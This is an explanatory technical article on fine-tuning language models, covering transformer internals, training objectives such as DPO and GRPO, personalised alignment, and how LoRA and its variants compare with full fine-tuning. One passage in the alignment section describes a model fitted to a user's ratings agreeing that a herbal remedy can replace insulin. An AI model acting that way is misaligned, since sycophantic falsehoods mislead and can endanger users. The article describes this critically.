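# LoRA and Surgical Fine-Tuning for Aligning and Personalising Language Models

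## What does fine-tuning change in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is any training after that, usually on far less data and with a narrower aim, such as making the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests, or write the way one person likes. Fine-tuning changes the values of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that pretraining set, but usually keeps the same architecture and vocabulary.

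Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. It takes a lot of computation and produces a complete new copy of the model for each purpose, which is hard to justify when the purpose is to suit a single user. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and surgical fine-tuning are two ways to reduce the computation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, while surgical fine-tuning trains a few of the existing layers and freezes the rest.

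### Inside a transformer block

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, and the most common kind generates text from left to right. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector passes through a stack of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes an update from it and adds that update back, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last block, another matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

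Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer. Only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. It uses four weight matrices: $W_Q$ (query), $W_K$ (key), $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output). For the token at position $i$, the layer multiplies the token's vector by $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by $W_K$ to get a key and by $W_V$ to get a value. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. Softmax turns these dot products into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the layer uses those weights to average the values. $W_O$ then maps the average back to a vector of length $d$, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

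The layer runs this procedure many times in parallel, once for each attention head. Every head has its own slice of the four matrices and works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Leaving out normalisation steps, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of head $h$ in a form equivalent to

$$\text{head}_h(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j .$$

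The query and key slices set the weights $a^h_{ij}$, which determine which positions the head takes information from. The value and output slices determine what information it carries over. Programmers usually implement the layer by joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own block of $W_O$ and adding up the results. A head therefore corresponds to a definite block of rows in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ and a block of columns in $W_O$, so one can train a single head by updating its blocks and freezing those of the other heads.

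The MLP layer processes each position separately. In the standard design, it has two matrices and computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function applied to one number at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the layer as a kind of memory, in which each hidden unit adds its own fixed vector to the stream when one particular pattern is present in the incoming vector.

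Most of the weights are in the MLP layers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method, follows the convention of setting the MLP's hidden width to four times $d$. Each block then has $4d^2$ weights in its four attention matrices and $8d^2$ in its two MLP matrices. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has $d = 12{,}288$ and 96 blocks, so each block holds about 1.8 billion weights and the whole stack holds about 174 billion of the model's 175 billion. Newer designs vary the proportions. To a first approximation, fine-tuning a model of this kind changes the entries of six matrices per block.

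### What a training step keeps in memory

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is bad. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning repeats this over many batches of examples.

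The training program computes the gradient by running the model forwards on a batch and then working backwards from the loss, layer by layer. Suppose a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $h = Wx$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$. The program therefore needs $\delta$, which it gets from the layers above, and $x$, which it must either save during the forward pass or compute again. These saved intermediate values are called activations.

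Someone who only uses a model has to hold its weights and some working space. Training adds the activations, one gradient entry per trainable weight, and the optimiser state. The last of these exists because few people train language models with the bare step above. The popular optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients $g$ and one of their squares:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2) g^2,$$

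and then moves the weight by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$ (the full rule has small corrections to this). The average $m$ smooths out noise between batches, and dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ evens out the step sizes between weights whose gradients differ greatly in scale. Both averages have to stay in memory from one step to the next. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper on training memory, find that optimiser state is usually the largest of the per-weight costs, and in their standard setup a weight that takes 2 bytes in use takes 16 in training, before any activations. The burden depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent keeps no state at all, and the newer optimiser Muon, according to *BitSparse* (2026), needs one buffer per weight where Adam needs two.

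According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), the memory used by gradients and optimiser state grows with the number of trainable weights, whereas the memory used by activations depends on the size of the model, the batch and the length of the text. Freezing a weight therefore removes its gradient and optimiser state, but the weight itself stays in memory because the forward pass still uses it. Activation memory shrinks much less, because the backward pass must go through every frozen layer between the loss and the lowest trainable weight. If all the trainable weights are near the top of the stack, the backward pass can stop early.

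### Three training signals

The loss is where the wanted behaviour enters, and developers have three main ways of supplying it.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples. Each one pairs a prompt $q$ with a target answer $y$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, note that the sum usually runs over the answer only, with the prompt serving as context. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like the targets. An example of this kind shows one good answer and carries no direct information about which other answers would be worse.

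Preference pairs do carry that information. Here each item holds a prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. The standard method for learning directly from such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

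$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\right),$$

averaged over the pairs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may drift from the reference. A step on this loss raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It also weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it, so pairs that are already in the right order contribute little.

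In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. This is how Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT. DPO pursues the same objective without the separate reward model. For mathematics or code the score can instead come from an automatic check of the result. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

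$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty if the model moves too far from a reference model.

Developers often fine-tune a model in three stages, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did for the open model in *Olmo 3*. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) roughly distinguishes what each stage does: supervised examples teach format and basic instruction-following, preference training shapes style and tastes that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked.

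The choice of training signal is separate from the choice of weights to train. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA works with any training objective, and the same is true of training a subset of layers. Either method may work better with some objectives than with others, so a finding about LoRA with supervised examples may not hold for LoRA with reinforcement learning.

### Alignment to everyone and alignment to one person

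Alignment broadly means getting an AI system's behaviour to fit human values and intentions, which raises the question of whose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their 40 or so hired labellers and the researchers themselves, rather than to "human values" more widely. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) go further and describe such training as accidental personalisation to crowdworkers.

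There is a simple way to see what gets lost. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, treat the target of ordinary alignment as an average over users,

$$\pi_s(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\pi_p(y \mid u, c)\right],$$

where $\pi_p(y \mid u, c)$ describes which answers user $u$ would prefer in context $c$. If half the users want a long answer and half a short one, a model that matches the average perfectly will still give each person the wrong length half the time. More data of the same kind will not fix that, because the model has no information about which user it is serving.

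User-specific alignment means adapting a model's behaviour to one person's preferences, within limits that hold for all users. In *Personalization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) count fine-tuning as personalisation only when it serves the preferences of a particular user or group, which excludes training a model to do better at a task in general. Kirk and colleagues distinguish among preferences about communication (such as length and formality), a user's values, and facts about the user that the model should retain. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a psychological scheme of 19 basic values, none of which counts as good or bad in itself, and fits answers to the priority one person gives each value.

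General norms and personal preferences are often compatible. Guan and colleagues imagine two people asking about gene editing. One wants clinical data and a detailed account of the risks, while the other wants a plain comparison and a simple statement that doctors are still testing for safety. An honest answer can satisfy either of them, because honest answers can vary widely in vocabulary and detail.

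Suppose a user is convinced that a herbal remedy can replace insulin and marks down every answer that disagrees. This preference conflicts with the norms of honesty and avoiding harm. A model that fits the user's ratings closely will end up agreeing. This is sycophancy, which means giving the answer a user seems to want instead of the one the model has better grounds for. Guan and colleagues would rank universal values above personal preferences, and optimise for those preferences only within the boundaries the values set. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which national or international rules bind everyone, the provider may add its own restrictions, and the user chooses within what remains.

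These rules are sensible, but the DPO loss doesn't enforce them. A pair in which the user preferred an agreeable falsehood has the same form as one in which the user preferred a shorter answer, so a gradient step treats them alike. Enforcing the rules requires filtering the user's data, mixing in other training examples, or perhaps restricting which parts of the model the user's data can change.

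### Two ways to train less

Full fine-tuning changes a model's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ has as many entries as the model has weights. Hu and colleagues call this the main drawback of full fine-tuning, because each new task, and by extension each new user, needs its own $\Delta\theta$. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods train only a small number of weights, and the methods compared here do this in two ways.

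One way to fine-tune a model is to freeze its existing weights and add a small correction. For a weight matrix $W_0$ and input $x$, the layer then computes $W_0x + \Delta W x$. Training adjusts only $\Delta W$, which is built from far fewer numbers than $W_0$ contains. LoRA builds it as the product of two thin matrices. The trained matrices across the model form an adapter, and many people can use the same frozen model with a different adapter for each person.

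Selective tuning trains some of the model's existing weights in the ordinary way and freezes the rest, without adding new ones. One form, surgical fine-tuning, trains a small contiguous group of layers chosen to suit the desired change. Another, pinpoint tuning, trains only the individual attention heads that researchers have found to drive one behaviour.

LoRA can correct every block of the model, but it can alter each matrix's output in only a limited number of independent directions. Surgical fine-tuning can change the chosen weights in any way but leaves the rest frozen. LoRA should therefore do well when the wanted change is simple in form, even if it is spread through the whole model, and surgical fine-tuning should do well when the change is local, even if it is complicated. A given change in behaviour might be both simple and local, or neither. The two methods can also be combined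 by attaching LoRA corrections to a few chosen layers or to one type of matrix. Hu and colleagues, for example, adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP layers frozen.

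## How does LoRA work?

Take a single weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, such as the query matrix of one block. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices beside it. $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, which is usually tiny compared with the width of the matrix. The layer now computes

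$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

which is the same as using the matrix

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in place of $W_0$.

$A$ first reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ then expands them into a correction the same length as the output. Each row of $A$ detects one pattern in the input, and the layer adds the matching column of $B$ when that pattern is present. $BA$ can have as many non-zero entries as $W_0$, but the correction is always a weighted sum of the $r$ columns of $B$.

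The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the correction. $BAx$ is a sum of $r$ terms, so dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune the learning rate when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and did not tune it, because with the Adam optimiser, changing $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

### Training and merging

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. To see why only one of the two matrices starts at zero, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The chain rule gives

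$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\delta\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top\delta\,x^\top .$$

The gradient for $A$ has $B$ as a factor. Because $B$ starts at zero, this gradient is zero on the first step and only $B$ changes. After that, both matrices change. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

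Only $A$ and $B$ get weight gradients, since $W_0$ stays frozen.

Here is one training step with actual numbers. Let

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 3 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_0x = \begin{pmatrix}3\\2\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the right output for this input is $(3, 4, 2)$ and the loss is half the squared distance from it. Then $\delta$ is just the output minus the target, $(0, -2, 2)$. Take $r = \alpha = 1$, and say the random start gave $A = (1 \;\; 1 \;\; {-1})$, so that $Ax = 1 + 2 - 1 = 2$. The gradient for $B$ is $2\delta = (0, -4, 4)$. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $B$ from zeros to $(0, 0.4, -0.4)$ and leaves $A$ alone. The correction and the new matrix are

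$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.4 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & -0.4 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2\\ 0.4 & 1.4 & -0.4\\ 2.6 & -0.4 & 1.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is now $(3, 2.8, 3.2)$ and the loss has fallen from 4 to 1.44.

$BA$ has rank 1, so every row is a multiple of $A$. Since $Ax$ is a single number, every input gets the same correction, $B$, multiplied by that number. An input with $Ax = 0$ gets no correction. For example, $(1, 0, 1)$ produces $(3, 0, 4)$ both before and after the step. $A$ also starts to change on the next step, so training can change which inputs get a correction.

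LoRA trained 6 numbers here where full fine-tuning would have trained 9, which is only a small reduction. The reduction is greater for larger matrices, because LoRA trains $r(d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{in}})$ numbers per matrix instead of $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains $8 \times 8192 = 65{,}536$ numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.39% as many. The rank would have to reach 2048 before LoRA trained as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

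After training, one can compute $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store the result in place of $W_0$. The merged matrix has the same shape as $W_0$, so running the model takes no extra computation. Merging works because LoRA's correction is linear. Some earlier methods inserted small new layers between the existing ones, and these layers can't be folded into the old weights because they contain a non-linear function. Subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ from the merged matrix gives back $W_0$, and adding a different correction gives a different version of the model. A merged model can hold only one version at a time, however, so a provider that wants to serve several versions in one batch has to keep the LoRA matrices separate from $W_0$.

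### Why might a low rank be enough?

Eight directions aren't mathematically guaranteed to be enough, because the change that full fine-tuning makes to a 4096 by 4096 matrix could have any rank up to 4096. Hu and colleagues expected the rank to be low because an earlier result suggested that fine-tuning needs to adjust relatively few numbers.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze all of a model's weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $z$ of $n$ numbers. A fixed random projection $P$ spreads those numbers across the whole model:

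$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz .$$

They defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest $n$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, for example, the threshold is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed only about 200 numbers to reach the threshold for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about 800 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers than smaller ones. The researchers also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks along the way. It kept falling as pretraining went on, and was higher for the harder tasks. They interpret pretraining as learning a compression scheme for language tasks, so that a better pretrained model needs a shorter description of each new task.

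This evidence is suggestive, but 90% of the full score is a lenient bar on a yes-or-no task, where guessing already gets about half. More importantly, LoRA depends on a somewhat different claim, that the change to each weight matrix has low rank. Training only a few numbers doesn't imply this, because a random projection of even a single number will generally change each matrix by something of full rank. Hu and colleagues proposed low rank as a hypothesis and tested it on GPT-3 in several ways.

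The simplest test varied the rank on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. With LoRA on the query and value matrices, accuracy on WikiSQL was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64, and differences of half a point are within the noise. Accuracy on MultiNLI also barely changed, at 91.3%, 91.6% and 91.4% for the same ranks. Adapting only the query matrices gave lower accuracy at every rank, with a small gain from going above rank 1. Rank 1 was slightly too low for the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, which had to write restaurant descriptions from structured data. Its validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16 and then stopped improving.

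A flat curve could also mean that the extra directions learn something real that these tasks happen not to reward. To check this, Hu and colleagues compared the directions that different training runs found. They took the matrices $A$ from a rank-8 run and a rank-64 run, used singular value decomposition to sort each one's directions by strength, and measured the overlap between the top $i$ directions of one and the top $j$ of the other:

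$$\phi(i,j) = \frac{\lVert U_i^\top V_j \rVert_F^2}{\min(i,j)} .$$

The columns of $U_i$ and $V_j$ are the two sets of directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The measure is 0 if the two sets are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller space lies inside the larger. The strongest direction overlapped with a similarity above 0.5, while the others did not overlap significantly. Two rank-64 runs from different random starts also shared some directions, whereas two random matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues conclude that the top directions are the most useful and that the rest may be mostly noise accumulated during training. That fits the good results at rank 1, although directions that differ between runs aren't necessarily useless.

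"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also compares the learned update with the pretrained weights $W_0$. For one query matrix in the middle of GPT-3, projecting $W_0$ onto the four directions that a rank-4 update uses gave a Frobenius norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for four random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest. The update itself had a norm of 6.91, more than twenty times the 0.32. So the pretrained matrix already contained these directions weakly, and LoRA greatly amplified them. At rank 64 the factor was only about two, because most of the added directions needed little amplification.

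If this holds generally, LoRA mostly amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. It would therefore suit a change of tone or format, which the model can already produce when asked, better than it would suit new material. For example, if the new task were in a language absent from pretraining, Hu and colleagues would expect retraining the whole model to work better than LoRA with a small rank.

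### The 2021 results on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters, though researchers later disputed whether this is enough. They compared ways of dividing about 18 million trained parameters among these matrices. Applying LoRA only to the query matrices at rank 8 gave 70.4% on WikiSQL. Applying it to queries and keys at rank 4 gave 71.4%, and to queries and values at rank 4 gave 73.7%. Covering all four attention matrices at rank 2 also gave 73.7%, along with the best MultiNLI score of the group. A small rank on several matrices beat a larger rank on one, as one would expect if each matrix needs to change in only a few directions.

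The main comparison was with full fine-tuning. The table below also includes a method that trains only the bias vectors, small constants that the layers add to their outputs. SAMSum involves summarising chat conversations, and its score measures word overlap with a human summary.

| Method on GPT-3 | Trained numbers | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
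| Biases only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| LoRA, small | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on WikiSQL and beat it on the other two tasks. The smaller version of LoRA trained only a few thousandths of a percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. But training the biases alone also beat full fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which suggests that the full fine-tuning run there could have been better. It is safer to conclude that LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on these tasks, which were narrow and had plenty of data.

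Personalisation usually has far less data, so their experiment with random subsets of MultiNLI is more relevant to it. With 100 training examples, LoRA reached 63.8% accuracy and full fine-tuning 60.2%. With 1,000 or 10,000, the two were about level. Methods that train a prefix to the prompt did much worse with 100 examples, and one of them scored 37.6%, only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

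The paper also includes an early comparison with selective tuning, a GPT-2 Medium baseline that trained only the last two layers. That meant training about 25 million weights, against 0.35 million for LoRA. On the restaurant descriptions the results were fairly close. The last two layers scored 68.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, and LoRA scored 70.4. On WebNLG, where the model turns facts into sentences, the last two layers scored 36.0 and LoRA 55.3, and most of that gap came from subjects missing from the training data. This is evidence against training the last layers by default. It is weaker evidence about surgical fine-tuning, because these two layers weren't chosen to fit the task.

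### QLoRA, DoRA and AdaLoRA

Of the dozens of modifications to LoRA proposed since, QLoRA is probably the most useful in practice. It compresses the frozen model and leaves the correction unchanged. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) store each frozen weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. They divide the weights into blocks of 64, rescale each block by its largest entry, and round every weight to the nearest of the 16 levels. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the levels sit closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. A second round of compression shrinks the scale factors. Whenever the model needs a matrix, the program expands it back to 16 bits, multiplies, and passes gradients through it to $A$ and $B$, which stay in 16 bits throughout. This let the researchers fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB graphics processor.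 Across four sizes of the LLaMA model and two training sets, QLoRA averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 53.0% for LoRA on an uncompressed base. The method is still in use, for example in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), which applies it to predicting what proteins do. Merging is harder with QLoRA because $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ no longer falls on the 16 levels.

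DoRA changes the form of the correction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, treat each column of a weight matrix as having a length and a direction, and train the two separately:

$$W' = m\,\frac{W_0 + BA}{\lVert W_0 + BA\rVert_c} .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_c$ gives the length of each column, and $m$ is a trainable vector of lengths that starts at those of $W_0$. DoRA was designed this way because LoRA and full fine-tuning change weights differently. In a model for images and text, LoRA's changes in length and direction had a correlation of 0.83. Under full fine-tuning the correlation was −0.62, so a matrix that changed a lot in direction tended to change little in length. DoRA's correlation was −0.31. DoRA also raised the average score on eight commonsense tests from LoRA's 74.7% to 78.4% for LLaMA-7B, and from 80.8% to 85.2% for LLaMA3-8B. Like LoRA, it can be merged into the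 base model.

The learning rate may explain much of those gains. Liu and colleagues adjusted it for DoRA but took LoRA's settings from earlier work. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked at 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, on four models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, and searched for good settings for each method. The methods' best results were within 1–2% of each other. The best learning rate differed by a factor of ten between LoRA and one of the variants, so a test at a single shared rate can make either of two equal methods look better. Their tasks were reasoning, code and instruction-following, so the findings may not hold for one person's preferences. Someone with limited time should probably tune the learning rate of plain LoRA before trying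 a variant.

LoRA normally gives every matrix the same rank, whereas AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes the correction as $P\Lambda Q$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one strength $\lambda_i$ for each direction. A penalty in the loss keeps the directions in $P$ and $Q$ close to perpendicular. The method scores each direction by how much the loss would rise without it. It estimates this by multiplying each trained number by its gradient and smoothing over many batches. Training starts with about 1.5 times the intended total rank, and at regular intervals the method sets the lowest-scoring strengths to zero. The directions stay in memory, so one dropped by mistake can come back. AdaLoRA consistently gave more rank to the MLP layers, which Hu and colleagues had frozen, and to the blocks near the top of the model.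 With about 1.3 million trained numbers on DeBERTaV3-base, a model of 184 million weights, it averaged 89.3 on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 88.3 for LoRA. It also needs care with the learning rate, since *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found it clearly behind other methods when the rate was small.

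## When does LoRA learn as well as full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on narrow tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that it fell well behind on harder material, in programming and mathematics, at the ranks people normally use. In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues concluded in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* that the two methods learn equally well in most fine-tuning if a few settings are right. Much of the disagreement comes from those settings and from how much data each group trained on.

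Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran its tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512. It searched for the best learning rate for every condition, so that a badly chosen rate wouldn't skew the comparison. The supervised runs made one pass over Tulu 3, a set of instruction-following examples, or over part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning examples. The lab compared losses instead of benchmark scores because loss is less noisy.

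High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Lower-rank LoRA followed it at first, then kept improving but more slowly, and smaller ranks fell behind sooner. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this to mean that an adapter learns less efficiently once the data exceed its capacity. With a model of 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small differences between them probably don't mean much.

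A large replication found a small but consistent gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four commercial datasets, with 5,000 examples from each. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons. But LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. Going from rank 8 to rank 64 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, and rank 128 gave almost no further improvement, although the study used a single learning rate for all the ranks.

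### Learning rate and batch size

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Fitting a formula to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the factor seemed to be nearer 15. LoRA learns slowly at first because $B$ starts at zero, so a short run benefits from a higher rate. The lab has no good theoretical explanation for the factor of ten.

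Rank has surprisingly little effect on the best rate. To see why, write the correction as a sum of $r$ products, one for each column $b_i$ of $B$ and row $a_i$ of $A$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top .$$

LoRA's update is a sum of $r$ terms, all initialised from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same for each. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, whose expected value doesn't depend on $r$. In practice, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found much the same, and predicts that without the division by $r$ the best rate would fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$.

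The factor of ten may depend on the set-up. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with LoRA doing best at $10^{-3}$ for every model size. They lowered the learning rate gradually during each run, while Thinking Machines Lab held it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues held LoRA's rate at $10^{-3}$ throughout, the loss was 0.045 nats higher, so the schedule could explain part of the difference.

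There is less agreement about $\alpha$. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks worked well only if $\alpha$ grew with the rank, and recommend $\alpha = 2r$. Thinking Machines Lab used $\alpha = 32$ at every rank and couldn't improve on it. O'Neill and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 at rank 64 and also found 32 best.

Training LoRA at a learning rate that suits full fine-tuning can make it look much less effective than it is. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) compares the two methods on a test that counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds. Full fine-tuning solved 20.4% of the problems. Rank-32 LoRA solved 4.8% at the same learning rate, but 17.4% and 17.8% in two runs at four times that rate.

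*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each, with learning rates fixed in advance. A later search over learning rates showed that LoRA had scored 3.4 points below what it reached at its best rate, while full fine-tuning had scored only 0.2 points below. The learning rate alone could explain the original gap.

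Batch size also affects how well LoRA learns compared with full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind as the batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. The likely cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices instead of the full matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so using small batches usually avoids the problem. Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Beware of the Batch Size* that batch size also explains some of the conflicting results about LoRA variants, since the best size depends on the rank, the dataset and the model.

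### Attention layers or MLP layers?

Hu and colleagues' choice to adapt only the attention matrices now looks like a mistake for most purposes. Thinking Machines Lab found that in Llama-3.1-8B, MLP-only LoRA at rank 128 learned clearly better than attention-only LoRA at rank 256, though the two train about the same number of weights (0.24 and 0.25 billion). Adding attention to the MLP version brought no further benefit. The same held for a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel MLPs and sends each token through a few of them. Biderman and colleagues had already found that most of the gain on code came from the MLP layers.

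Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to all the weights. A small training step that makes token $j$ more likely moves the weights by $\eta g_j$, and this changes the log-probability of token $i$ by about

$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j .$$

These dot products therefore determine how learning from one example carries over to another. Each is a sum over all the weights, so the MLP layers, which have the most weights, usually contribute the most. Applying LoRA to every layer gives nearly the same dot products as full fine-tuning, so the two should learn similarly at first. If LoRA is not applied to the MLP layers, a large part of the sum is missing. The argument holds only for small changes to the weights, so it explains the start of training better than the end.

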